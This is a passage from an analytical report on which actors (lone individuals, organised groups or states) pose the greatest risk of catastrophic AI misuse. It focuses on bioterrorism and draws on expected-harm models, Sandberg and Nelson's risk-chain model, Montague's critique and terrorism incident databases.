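# Which actors pose the greatest risk of catastrophic AI misuse: lone individuals, organised groups or states

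## What does it mean for one class of actor to dominate the risk?

Catastrophic misuse of AI is the deliberate use of an AI system to help cause harm on a very large scale. Someone might use a chatbot to plan the release of a pathogen, for example, or turn an automated hacking tool on a power grid. The rules and safeguards that governments and AI companies need depend on who the attacker is likely to be. Preventing a foreign intelligence service from obtaining a model requires different measures from refusing dangerous questions from unskilled users. Some researchers see the main danger in the very large number of people with modest skills, others in a few capable groups, and others in states. Most of the literature on this dispute is about biological weapons, and cyberattacks are the main contrasting case.

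Misuse differs from other harms AI might cause because it is intentional. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses intent to distinguish misuse from accidents, and *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, covers only deliberate harm to public safety or national security. Misuse therefore excludes laboratory accidents and AI systems that escape their developers' control.

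There is less agreement on what counts as a catastrophe. Chin has in mind something like several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Two American state laws, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, set much lower thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) summarises them as applying to risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than a billion dollars of damage. Measured in lives, the two cut-offs differ by a factor of roughly a hundred thousand, and the choice between them can change which attackers look most dangerous.

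Attackers fall into three classes by size and resources. A lone individual acts without an organisation behind them. An organised non-state group pools people, money and skills, and ranges from a few conspirators to a wealthy sect or a criminal business. A state can use its armed forces, intelligence services and national laboratories, and can keep a programme going for years. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (Walsh, 2024) gives biological examples of groups and states: the Rajneesh movement, which contaminated salad bars in the United States with *Salmonella* in 1984; the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to attack with anthrax in 1993; and North Korea and Russia, which the US government assesses to have active biological weapons programmes.

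Insiders cut across these classes. An insider is a trained person who misuses legitimate access to materials, facilities or systems. An insider may act alone, from private motives, and still have access to a large institution's equipment. *Unmet Expectations* (2025), a survey of life scientists, follows the World Health Organization in treating people inside the laboratory, as well as those outside it, as a biosecurity concern. According to *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (2018), the only large-scale case of research-related misuse that Swiss life scientists could point to was the anthrax letters of 2001. In AI, NIST asks developers to plan for an employee who acts maliciously or works with an outside attacker. This report counts an insider who acts alone as an individual, though a very atypical one.

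### The expected-harm product

To compare the classes, analysts estimate the harm that each would do in an average year. This is the expected harm, and it is a product of four numbers:

*number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × harm if an attempt succeeds*

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) builds nine models of cyberattacks from these four factors. Anterola and colleagues combine the number of actors and their attempts into a single annual volume. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) breaks catastrophic terrorism down into attempt rate, success rate and severity. Counter-terrorism analysts have long used much the same breakdown, calling the factors threat, vulnerability and consequence. *Danger Zone*, the Combating Terrorism Center's review of more than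 60 articles and reports, found that the field largely defines risk in those terms.

The number of actors depends on whether the analyst counts everyone who has the means to try or only those who also want to. The narrower count has a proportionally higher attempt rate, so the product of the two figures stays the same. But the estimate will be wrong if the analyst takes the number of actors from one population, such as all biology graduates, and the attempt rate from another, such as known terrorists.

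The attempt rate depends on intent, a settled will to cause harm on a given scale, shown by action and not only by words. For states, it also depends on deterrence, which makes an attacker expect to lose more than it gains. The chance of success depends on capability (skill, money, equipment, people and time) and the strength of the defences. An attack usually needs a series of steps to go right, and *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) uses a model based on this to compare many weak actors with a few strong ones.

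Severity depends on the weapon and on how others respond once the attack has begun. Vaccines, masks and the speed of the public health response all change the death toll. Walsh points out that the factors therefore affect one another. A poisoner who picks a more dangerous strain of *Salmonella* may find it harder to obtain, which lowers the chance of success, and the unusual illness may bring a stronger response, which reduces the harm.

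### Total risk and added risk

The figures in the following table are invented. The table omits organised groups for simplicity and assumes that lone individuals and states both have a weapon that kills a million people when an attack succeeds.

| | Lone individuals | States |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| Attempts per year by the whole class | 1 | 0.01 |
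| Chance of success without AI | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Deaths if an attempt succeeds | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| **Expected deaths a year without AI** | **1,000** | **5,000** |
| Chance of success with AI | 0.01 | 0.6 |
| **Expected deaths a year with AI** | **10,000** | **6,000** |
| **Expected deaths a year added by AI** | **9,000** | **1,000** |

Expected deaths are long-run averages, and most years would see no deaths. Without AI, the individuals try once a year and succeed once in a thousand years, while the states try once a century and succeed once in two hundred years. The states dominate the risk by five to one, even though the individuals make 99 percent of the attempts.

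AI then multiplies the individuals' chance of success by ten and the states' by only 1.2. Total risk is all the expected harm from a class, and added risk is the part that exists only because of AI. Individuals now exceed states on both measures and account for nine-tenths of the added risk, but this result depends on the numbers chosen. If AI had raised the individuals' chance of success only to 0.004, their total risk would have been 4,000 deaths a year against the states' 6,000, and their added risk 3,000 against 1,000. States would still have posed the greatest risk, although AI would have increased the risk from individuals more. With the states' figures held fixed, this happens whenever AI raises the individuals' chance of success to between 0.002 and 0.006.

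The gap arises because added risk depends on how much room a class has to improve. States that already succeed in half their attempts can at most double their success rate, whereas individuals who succeed once in 1,000 attempts could in principle improve theirs several hundredfold. But AI might also lead states to attempt more attacks or deadlier ones, which this limit on success rates doesn't cap. In that case, a small proportional increase in a large risk can add more than a large proportional increase in a tiny one.

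A government dividing a biodefence budget needs to know the total risk, while a developer deciding whether to release a model has more use for the added risk. NIST's draft considers only the added risk, which it calls marginal risk. The added risk depends on the baseline. OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological capability, which Anterola and colleagues quote, compares a model with the tools of 2021. NIST asks developers to account for the tools attackers already have, including existing AI models. A new model could therefore look dangerous against the tools of 2021 but add almost nothing to what last year's models already offered.

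Walsh applies this subtraction to something closer to data. OpenAI had asked 100 people to write plans for five tasks that together covered the making of a biological threat. Half had only the internet and half also had a chatbot, and experts scored the accuracy of each answer from 0 to 10. Walsh treated the scores as a stand-in for the chance of success at each step, multiplied the five steps together in 10,000 simulated runs, and assumed that a successful attack would kill 100,000 people. This gave 500 expected deaths without the chatbot and 1,700 with it, an added risk of 1,200 deaths. Walsh offers the calculation as a demonstration of the method, and its result shouldn't be relied on for much more. Writing a good plan is much easier than carrying one out, and Walsh reports that OpenAI's own analysis found no statistical difference between the groups. The calculation also assumes that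 an attacker has already decided to try, so the added deaths would average 1,200 a year with one attempt a year and 12 a year with one attempt a century.

AI can affect any of the four factors. Kempkey and colleagues judge that AI-assisted planning will probably increase both the number of attempts at catastrophic terrorism and their success rate, but will affect severity less because physical obstacles remain. In the cyber models of Murray and colleagues, all four factors contribute to the increase in risk, and AI does not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. They advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, but the mixed pattern is a reason not to assume, as the invented example does, that the weakest actors always gain most.

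### Catastrophe size, weapon and period

A ranking of actors by risk holds only for a stated size of catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues estimate that open public access to a highly capable model would add about $68 billion a year in harm from cyberattacks. Some $50 billion of that comes from the two lowest of their five tiers of attacker, through phishing, email fraud and ordinary malware. Hardly any of those incidents comes near a billion dollars, so low-skill attackers dominate the yearly total but almost disappear when only single incidents above a billion dollars are counted. Anterola and colleagues chose their inputs for illustration and describe the lower tiers' large share as a modelling choice, but the effect of the cut-off does not depend on the exact figures.

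Which class of actor dominates expected deaths depends largely on how quickly attacks become rarer as they become larger. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) use an estimate from earlier studies of chemical and biological terrorism that an attack ten times as deadly is about a third as likely. If that holds, each tenfold increase in size contributes about three times as many expected deaths as the one before it. Nearly all the expected deaths then come from the largest attacks, and a class that commits most of the attacks but cannot reach that size contributes little. Millett and Snyder-Beattie rightly call their extrapolation naive, since it extends a pattern from much smaller attacks to one that kills five billion people.

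Motives also change with scale. Many groups and governments might accept thousands of deaths for a political aim, but far fewer would accept millions. An attack that kills nearly everyone would also kill the attacker's own population, which gives a state a strong reason to hold back but would not deter someone who wants humanity to end. So the class of actor that poses the most risk at one scale may pose little at another, because it lacks either the ability or the motive.

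How much harm an attacker can do with given resources depends on the weapon. A contagious pathogen spreads from person to person, so a small attacker who succeeded in using one might kill as many people as a state could. That is why the invented example can give both classes the same million deaths. A chemical weapon does not spread this way, so the number of deaths depends much more on how much of it the attacker can make and deliver. Cyberattacks are very numerous but mostly cause small losses, which analysts usually count in money. Different attackers can also use the same AI capability for different purposes. NIST gives the example of a criminal organisation and a nation state that both use automated searching for software flaws, and asks developers to assess the two separately.

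The ranking also depends on the period it covers. Suppose that in the invented example AI has no effect for five years and its full effect for the next five. Over the decade, individuals account for 5 × 1,000 + 5 × 10,000 = 55,000 expected deaths, and states for 5 × 5,000 + 5 × 6,000 = 55,000. Individuals would lead if the change came a year earlier, and states would lead if it came a year later. State attempts are also unlikely to be evenly spread over time. A rate of one in a thousand per year may average long stretches of peace with a few years of war in which the danger is many times higher, so a ranking for next year can differ from a ranking for the century.

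### When averages mislead

The product has a further weakness, which matters most for large and mixed classes such as lone individuals. It multiplies the average attempt rate of a class by its average chance of success, and this gives the right answer only if the people who try are, on average, as able as the people who do not. In general,

*average of (attempt rate × success) = average attempt rate × average success + covariance of the two*

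where the covariance is positive if able people are more likely to try and negative if they are less likely.

Consider again the million individuals without AI, whose average chance of success is 0.001. Suppose that 2,000 of them are specialists who would succeed half the time and that the rest would always fail, which gives the same average. The class as a whole still makes one attempt a year. If specialists are as inclined to attack as anyone else, the expected toll is still 1,000 deaths a year. If they are ten times as inclined, it is about 10,000. If only specialists ever attack, it is 500,000, and if they never do, it is zero. The average attempt rate and the average chance of success are the same in every case, so the covariance between them can matter more than the whole effect of AI in the original example. Judging which case is closest to the truth requires evidence about the people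 who want mass death.

The same arithmetic affects how much risk AI adds. If the people who want to attack are mostly unskilled, the risk without AI is lower than the averages suggest, and an AI system that gives them skill removes the constraint that kept it low. The same system adds less risk if those people are mostly specialists already.

In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008), Cox objected that the formula, used in terrorism risk analysis, doesn't adjust for correlations among its terms. Brown and Cox added in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that such correlations can reverse the formula's rankings. Using the formula to rank classes of attacker could therefore put them in the wrong order.

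Attackers also create a correlation by choosing when to act. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes a hypothetical attacker with two plans, one with a 30 percent chance of working and the other with 60 percent. Without further information, he tries the better plan and succeeds 60 percent of the time. If he can find out beforehand whether each plan will work, he attacks only when at least one will. The chance that he attacks then falls from 100 to 72 percent, but every attack succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 60 to 72 percent. An AI system that could reliably tell people which of their plans would fail might similarly reduce the number of attempts but increase the harm.

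The breakdown is still useful. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) judged threat, vulnerability and consequence a suitable framework for breaking down risk, though it described risk as a function of the three, which need not mean a simple product. The remedy is to divide each class into groups of similar actors, calculate the product for each group and add the results. Anterola and colleagues do something similar in their biological model, where they set the chance of success at each step separately for each tier of attacker, because a team skilled enough to clear one laboratory step is more likely to clear the next. Among lone individuals, the most important division is probably between trained and untrained people, with insiders as a separate group because they are so few that an average over a million people would barely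 reflect them.

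## When do many weak actors outweigh a few strong ones?

Many weak actors outweigh a few strong ones when their advantage in numbers is larger than their disadvantage in ability. Far more people have some training in biology than there are states that could run a weapons programme. But a biological attack takes several steps, and a modest difference in ability at each step compounds into an enormous one over the whole sequence. Sandberg and Nelson built a model to find out which effect is larger (*Health Security*, 2020).

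### Sandberg and Nelson's model

The model is a risk chain, in which an attack is a series of N steps leading from an actor's intent to a biological event. The actor must complete all of them. Each actor has a certain amount of power, which corresponds roughly to capability.

Power follows a power law, a distribution in which weak actors are common and each doubling of power cuts the number of actors by the same factor. City sizes and large fortunes roughly follow this pattern. An actor's chance of passing a step follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays near zero for weak actors, climbs steeply in between and levels off near certainty for strong ones. Passing one step doesn't change the chance of passing the next, so if an actor passes each of N equally hard steps with probability p, its chance of completing the chain is p^N.

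Multiplying the number of actors at each level of power by their chance of completing every step of an attack gives the relative likelihood that a perpetrator comes from that level. Sandberg and Nelson find that if an attack occurs, the perpetrator would probably be a powerful actor, even though weaker actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely source. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on what actors can do.

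The main result is about who is likely to be responsible once an attack has succeeded. It doesn't show how often attacks succeed or how many people they kill. The model mainly covers the number of actors and their chance of success, which are two of the four factors multiplied to get expected harm.

### Why the number of steps matters

A simplified derivation shows why the reversal occurs. It keeps the general shape of Sandberg and Nelson's model but does not reproduce their equations.

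Let x be an actor's power, and suppose that the density of actors falls as x^(−α), where a larger α means that strong actors are rarer. Suppose also that the chance of passing one step grows as x^k, which can hold only while that chance is well below 1. The chance of passing N steps then grows as x^(kN). If actors at every level of power are equally likely to try, the density of successful perpetrators is proportional to

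*x^(−α) × x^(kN) = x^(kN−α)*

When kN is greater than α, the density rises with power because ability increases faster than the number of actors falls. When kN is smaller than α, the density falls with power, and the weakest actors are the most likely perpetrators. Removing steps lowers kN without changing α, so it shifts the distribution towards weaker actors.

Density counts actors per unit of power, so a comparison of classes must also account for the range of power each class covers. The range from 100 to 200, for example, is ten times as wide as the range from 10 to 20. If each class spans one doubling of power, its total number of successes is proportional to x^(kN−α+1), and stronger classes have more successes when kN exceeds α − 1.

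If α = 5 and k = 1, each doubling of power leaves one-sixteenth as many actors in the class and doubles each actor's chance of passing a step. Over six steps, the chance of completing the chain rises 64-fold, so the stronger class produces 64/16 = 4 times as many successes as the weaker one. Over three steps, the chance rises only eightfold, and the stronger class produces half as many. Over four steps, the two classes produce the same number.

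The chance of passing a step must level off as power grows, because it can't exceed 1. One curve that does this is p = x/(1 + x), which is S-shaped when power is plotted on a logarithmic scale. With this curve and the same α, the most likely perpetrators are those who pass each step with probability 1 − 4/N, which is one-third for a chain of six steps and two-thirds for a chain of twelve. Beyond that level, extra power increases the chance of success too little to make up for the falling number of actors. The most likely perpetrator therefore has an intermediate level of power, even when the chain is long, though that level rises as the chain gets longer.

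### An example with three classes

The following example uses invented figures for individuals, organised groups and states. It assumes that every actor tries exactly once, so the results do not account for intent.

| | Individuals | Groups | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Chance of passing each step | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| **Expected successes, 3 steps** | **1,000** | **125** | **7.3** |
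| **Expected successes, 6 steps** | **1** | **15.6** | **5.3** |
| **Expected successes, 12 steps** | **0.000001** | **0.24** | **2.8** |
| **Expected successes, 6 steps, individuals raised to 0.2** | **64** | **15.6** | **5.3** |

Individuals lead when there are three steps, groups when there are six and states when there are twelve. There are 100,000 individuals for every state, but a state is nine times as likely to pass a given step. That makes a state 9^3 = 729 times as likely to complete three steps, which the individuals' numbers easily make up for, and 9^6 = 531,441 times as likely to complete six, which they don't. States first outweigh individuals at six steps.

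Small improvements for weak actors compound in the same way. Doubling the individuals' chance of success at each of six steps multiplies their total successes by 2^6, or 64, which puts them well ahead of both groups and states. They would overtake the states at a per-step chance of only about 0.13, and the groups at about 0.16. The states' total would rise only from 5.3 to 10 even if they succeeded at every step.

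*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, gives a modelled estimate that AI might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, with high uncertainty. The whole increase could come from a relative improvement of about 37 percent in the chance of success at each of six independent steps. Whether AI has produced such gains would need to be tested empirically.

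The number of steps is partly the modeller's choice. Walsh divides a biological attack into five, while *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), a paper on European AI regulation, uses seven. Relabelling one step as two doesn't make an attack harder. If a modeller splits a step that individuals pass with probability 0.1, each half should get a probability of about 0.32, so that the product is still 0.1. Giving each half 0.1 would make individuals look ten times weaker than they are. So it is safer to compare each class of actor's chance of completing the whole chain than to count steps. For this comparison, a chain counts as shorter when strong actors' total advantage over weak ones has shrunk.

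### What happens when the assumptions fail

The independence assumption tends to understate the danger from a large class whose members differ in skill. Suppose that 10,000 of the million individuals have good laboratory training and pass each step with probability 0.7, while the rest do slightly worse than before, so that the average stays at 0.1. Six steps now yield about 1,180 expected successes instead of one, nearly all of them from the trained minority. In the extreme case, where anyone who passes the first step passes all the others, the expected number of successes would be 100,000 for the million individuals and nine for the ten states.

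Sandberg and Nelson's approach avoids part of this error because it calculates the chance of success separately at each level of power. But two actors with equal resources can still differ in a skill that several steps require. Anterola and colleagues, who also separate attackers into tiers in their biological model, address this by making the chance of passing each step conditional on having passed all the earlier ones. The product of these chances is then exact, whether or not the steps are independent. However, conditional chances are harder to measure. An experiment that tests one step on ordinary volunteers may greatly underestimate the success rate of people who have already passed three difficult steps.

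Having more than one route through a step also helps weak actors. Anterola and colleagues count a step as passed if any one of its possible routes works. Two independent routes with a 0.1 chance each give a combined chance of 0.19, almost double. If each of the six steps had a second such route, the individuals in the example would have 47 expected successes instead of one. States with two routes at 0.9 each for every step would go from 5.3 expected successes to 9.4. The same arithmetic applies to repeated tries, but these take time and money, so they are easier for an actor who is already strong. Walsh adds that some attacks may not include every step in a standard chain, and warns that such models can oversimplify.

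The least realistic assumption is probably that power can be measured on a single scale. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point's *Biology's Tectonic Shifts and Novel Risks* predicts that the greater biological threat will come from novel risks posed by trained insiders, unethical tinkerers and state-sponsored proxies. An insider may have no money or followers but excellent skills and access to a laboratory. A proxy may be a small group that draws on a state's resources. Neither is equally capable at every step of the chain.

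An insider might be as good as a state at four laboratory steps and no better than an ordinary individual at the other two. That person's chance of completing the chain would be 0.9^4 × 0.1^2, or about 0.0066, which is 6,561 times the ordinary individual's chance. About 150 such insiders would produce as many expected successes as a million ordinary individuals. The model can represent these insiders only if it assigns each actor a separate ability at each step, rather than one overall level.

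The comparison also depends on intent and harm. Even in a long chain, the weaker class can lead if its members are more willing to attack. With six steps, individuals in the example would match states if each individual were a little over five times as likely to try as each state. With three steps, states would match individuals only if each state were about 137 times as likely to try as each individual. A difference in deaths per success would change the totals in the same way. The model therefore can't rank the classes by expected harm without estimates of how willingness and severity vary with power, and the evidence on willingness is thin because people who want mass death are rare.

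### Montague's objection

The remaining assumption is that all steps are about equally hard. Sandberg and Nelson themselves relax it and find that the hardest step then sets the main limit. Suppose each individual has a 90% chance of passing each of five steps but only a one-in-a-million chance of passing a sixth. A million such individuals would have about 0.6 expected successes. Perfect help with all five easier steps would raise this to 1, whereas making success at the sixth step ten times as likely would raise it to 5.9.

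This matters for claims about AI tools that help with several steps at once. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* judges that ESM3, an AI model for proteins, could plausibly make four of the seven steps in an attack easier. Citing Sandberg and Nelson, the paper argues that easing several steps in effect shortens the chain and so helps actors with few resources. That follows mathematically if the four steps were serious obstacles. But if weak actors already had a 90% chance of passing each one, even perfect assistance would raise their overall chance of success by only about half. The paper calls its judgement about the four steps subjective, and the number of steps eased gives little idea of how much easier the whole attack becomes.

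In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023), Montague, then at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, argues that one step in the chain is vastly harder than the others and rules out everyone except deliberate, well-resourced actors. He presents this as a challenge to Sandberg and Nelson, who in his summary attribute most of the danger to weak individuals as a class. Their abstract gives a different main result: the likely perpetrator is highly powered, and weak actors overtake strong ones only as the number of steps falls. Montague's claim fits their model well, because if he is right about the real chain, the model also points to strong actors.

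He limits his argument to biological agents that could cause a global catastrophe, which he says must meet three requirements. The agent must spread over large areas without help, because otherwise it reaches only as far as the delivery system carries it, as with a chemical weapon. It must be novel, because defenders already understand familiar diseases and often have treatments for them. And its developers must go through repeated cycles of designing, building, testing and learning, as with any other technology.

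The first two requirements conflict because neither defenders nor the maker know how a novel agent will behave. Montague argues that an organism's own properties contribute perhaps one percent to its spread, and its hosts and surroundings contribute the rest. A developer therefore can't calculate spread from the design and has to test it. Laboratories are poorly suited to this because scientists build them to keep out the messy conditions that determine spread in the real world. Each design change requires new tests, which must run in sequence because each round depends on the results of the last. Testing in the open would expose the project to the authorities. Montague estimates that this "spread testing" is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps.

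He doesn't expect AI to remove the obstacle, because he thinks the problem is a lack of data about the environment, not a lack of intelligence. He compares it to the equation Y = X + 7, which no amount of mathematical skill can solve without more information.

Montague concludes from this that lone individuals and very small organisations can't afford the repeated rounds of testing. Nobody could develop such an agent by accident, since nobody would redesign it many times without a purpose. States could afford the work, but Montague says they broadly avoid biological weapons because they have easier ways to make war. That leaves a possible middle range of organisations that are large enough to pay for the project, motivated enough to do harm, and inconspicuous enough to escape notice. He names Aum Shinrikyo and the Rajneesh movement as examples of the small ideological groups that remain most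 relevant.

### How far the objection holds

The best reply relies on Montague's own concession that an attacker can avoid both the conflict over novelty and the expense of testing by choosing a known agent whose spread is already understood. Montague excludes this attacker from his model as a "biological" rather than a "biotechnological" actor. But a comparison of expected deaths should include weak actors if they can cause a catastrophe with a known agent, however they are classified.

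Montague argues that familiarity with a disease limits the harm it can do. He accepts that smallpox is an exception to his rule that engineered threats will be novel, but expects that existing vaccines, tests and expertise would probably make an outbreak containable. This is plausible where governments recognise the disease early and have enough vaccine, but less so elsewhere. He accepts that known agents can be dangerous, and he treats novelty as a matter of degree. He also suggests that his model may not apply to agriculture, because farms are more uniform and predictable than wild environments. His case is therefore strongest for a novel agent that threatens humanity as a whole, and much weaker for an attack that kills thousands, which may not require an agent that spreads from person to person.

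His one-percent estimate is also doubtful. He bases it largely on a host being far more complex than a virus, comparing the 25 genes of the virus that causes COVID-19 with the roughly 27,000 of a human. But greater complexity doesn't imply greater influence. In a footnote he contrasts COVID-19, which spread around the world in months, with rabies, which has almost no potential for global spread. Both viruses infect the same human population, so much of the difference must come from the viruses. Montague is right that an agent's design alone can't determine how it will spread, but that doesn't mean knowledge of the agent contributes almost nothing.

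No cost figures or experiments support the claim that spread testing is up to tens of millions of times harder. His argument about data also doesn't show that AI would leave the cost of testing unchanged, because the total depends on the number of rounds as well as the cost of each. Walsh points out that AI design tools could reduce the number of design-build-test-learn cycles in biological engineering generally, saving time and money, though he found too little published evidence to say by how much. In one study he discusses, a machine-learning method achieved a nearly 29-fold improvement over a traditional one, but the team spent more than 12 months developing it. The method that did best on the first task did worst on a second, very similar one. This evidence, from 2023, concerned ordinary engineering tasks, not spread in the open. It is consistent with AI helping a well-funded team without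 bringing the work within a lone individual's reach.

Some attackers might also skip the tests. Montague thinks an untested novel agent would most likely fail to spread or turn out not to be very novel. If so, each attempt has a very low but nonzero chance of success, and the danger again depends on how many people would try.

Montague supports his preference for mid-sized groups less well than his doubts about individuals. He reaches it by elimination and words it cautiously, and neither of his examples developed a novel agent that spread by itself. The Rajneesh movement used *Salmonella*, and Aum Shinrikyo's anthrax attacks failed. His argument also requires a group large enough to pay for repeated testing yet small enough to escape notice, but his own policy proposal assumes that testing on this scale leaves traces that investigators can find. Very few groups, or none, may meet both conditions.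 He also sets states aside in a single sentence, on the grounds that they have easier ways to make war, and this claim needs much more support.

Montague's analysis also helps with the problem of proxies, because it defines the actor as whoever develops the agent, even if someone else releases it. By this definition, a small group that obtains a finished weapon from a state is only as dangerous as the state's programme made it. This is a sensible way to assess a development programme, but a risk model also has to include the transfer, because theft or a deliberate handover could let a weak actor skip most of the chain. The number of people able to carry out the last step would then matter a great deal.

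### Intelligence or access control

Montague's view of the hardest step leads him to argue that governments should concentrate on intelligence work that can detect a large development programme or an unusual organism in the environment, and give less weight to access controls such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. He thinks any organisation that can afford spread testing could easily get around such controls, and that the weaker actors they stop were never a serious threat. He adds that controls slow the legitimate researchers who develop countermeasures, and may push malicious buyers away from ordinary suppliers, where investigators are more likely to notice them.

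Sandberg and Nelson instead stress the need to keep the steps to a biological event sufficiently difficult and hard to bypass. In the invented six-step example, a control that cuts individuals' chance of completing one step from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces their expected successes from 1 to 0.1. States that can evade the control still have 5.3 expected successes, so the total risk barely changes. With three steps, the same control prevents 900 of the individuals' 1,000 expected successes and removes most of the risk from all three classes together. Access controls therefore help most where the chain is short enough for weak actors to pose most of the risk, as it may be for known agents, while intelligence helps most against the large programmes Montague has in mind. A government unsure which kind of chain it faces has reason to use both, provided the controls don't deter the suspicious orders that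 investigators look for.

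## How rare are people who both want mass death and could pursue it?

The expected-harm product and the risk chain both require an estimate of how often people try to cause mass death. The only direct evidence is past attacks and plots, few of which are of the relevant kind. Ouvry, a company that makes protective equipment, counted 201,183 terrorist events over 49 years. Attackers used explosives or firearms in roughly four-fifths of them, chemical weapons in 344, and biological weapons in 36 (about one event in 5,600).

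### What the catalogues count

Carus (1998), in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, tried to document every case since 1900 in which someone illicitly used, acquired, threatened to use or took an interest in a biological agent. By the 2001 revision he had researched 269 allegations and could confirm 180 cases with non-state perpetrators, of which 137 were threats or hoaxes. The perpetrators obtained an agent in 33 cases and used it, or tried to, in 21, mostly for ordinary criminal reasons such as murdering a particular person. Terrorist groups account for only five of the 21, and Carus could verify harm to people from just one of them, the Rajneeshees, whose salad-bar attack made 751 people ill and killed nobody. He found that at least two groups, Aum Shinrikyo and R.I.S.E., clearly wanted mass murder. R.I.S.E. was a small American group of the 1970s whose founders hoped to kill most of humanity.

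START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, keeps a more detailed catalogue of recent plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Binder and Ackerman (2019), in *Pick Your POICN*, introduced an earlier version with 517 events from 1990 to 2017. According to START's *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database*, it includes only ideologically motivated incidents, which range from plots and "proto-plots" to failed attempts and attacks. Its successor, described in Binder (2025), *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal*, has 593 events up to 2024. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, and 28 of the attacks involved a biological agent. Since 2011, all the biological attacks in the database have used toxins, which are poisons made by living organisms and can't spread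 from person to person.

Chemical weapons cause nearly all the deaths. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) counts 965 deaths in events involving chemical agents and 19 in events involving biological ones, using START's data up to 2020. *Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks* finds much the same balance in a separate source, the Global Terrorism Database.

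| Source | Period | What it covers | Cases | Biological cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carus | 1900–2000 | Confirmed biological cases, terrorist and criminal | 180, including 137 threats and hoaxes | All | No overall count |
| *Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks* | 1970–2018 | Terrorist attacks | 390 | 31 | 930 |
| Binder, ideological events | 1990–2024 | Plots and attacks | 593, including 284 attacks | 28 of the attacks | At least 546 from the agents themselves |
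| Binder, criminal events | Mainly 2014–2023 | Plots and attacks without an ideological motive | 71, including 48 attacks | 9 of the attacks | At least 64 |

The estimated rate of attempts depends on which of these cases are counted. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* puts bioterrorism at about one incident a year and cites other estimates of 0.35 to 3.5 a year for biocrimes and bioterrorism. But many of those incidents were threats or hoaxes, and most of the real attacks had few victims, so one a year would be many times too high as a rate of attempts at mass killing.

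Whether a count includes criminal cases also affects how dangerous lone individuals look. In START's ideological database, formal groups account for 64 percent of events and individuals for 14 percent. In its criminal database, individuals account for 87 percent. Binder also identifies 12 lone attackers who each killed at least five people with CBRN agents. They killed 203 people in total, and all 12 had criminal motives. Counting only terrorism therefore leaves out most lone attackers, including the deadliest. All these catalogues rely on public sources, so they miss plots that governments kept quiet. China's authorities reported 24 ideological events in 35 years, and 22 of them concerned a single group in 1998.

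### How deaths are spread across attacks

Most deadly terrorist attacks kill a few people, and a handful kill very many. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) covers 9,101 deadly attacks since 1968, which killed an average of 4.35 people each. The largest, in New York on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749 people, about 7 percent of all the deaths in the data.

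Above about 12 deaths, the death tolls of attacks follow a power law with an exponent of 2.38. In that range, the chance that an attack kills at least x people is proportional to x^(−1.38), so raising the minimum death toll tenfold makes attacks about 24 times as rare. The fitted curve implies about 30 attacks with 100 or more deaths, or one in every 300 attacks.

That is a much steeper fall than the threefold one in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, under which the largest attacks account for most expected deaths. On the steeper curve, each tenfold increase in size contributes only about 0.4 times (10/24) as many expected deaths as the one before, so small attacks account for more expected deaths than giant ones. The steeper figure rests on far more data, but nearly all of it concerns guns and bombs. The shallower curve may suit contagious diseases better, though very few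 biological attacks have killed anyone.

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) used data on smaller attacks to estimate the chance of one as deadly as the September 11 attack in New York, which killed 2,749 people. Their simplest model gives each deadly attack a chance of 2,749^(−1.4), or about 0.000015, of being that large. Over 9,101 attacks, this comes to a 13 percent chance of at least one. They consider this an underestimate, so the attack was less improbable than it seemed at the time. Their 2014 *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* suggests that the frequency of much smaller attacks may give accurate estimates for large ones.

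The method gets much weaker beyond the largest attack on record. The 2012 paper's second fit, to a different database, has an exponent of 2.91. Going from 2,749 deaths to a million makes an attack about 3,400 times rarer with the 2007 exponent and about 78,000 times rarer with the second. Neither estimate is much use if killing a million people takes a different kind of weapon. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls inferring future risks only from past experience the Lucretius problem.

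Death tolls are also an imperfect measure of intent because they depend on ability and luck. A bomb that fails to explode on a full aircraft adds nothing to the death toll, even though the bomber wanted to kill hundreds.

### What years without an attack can prove

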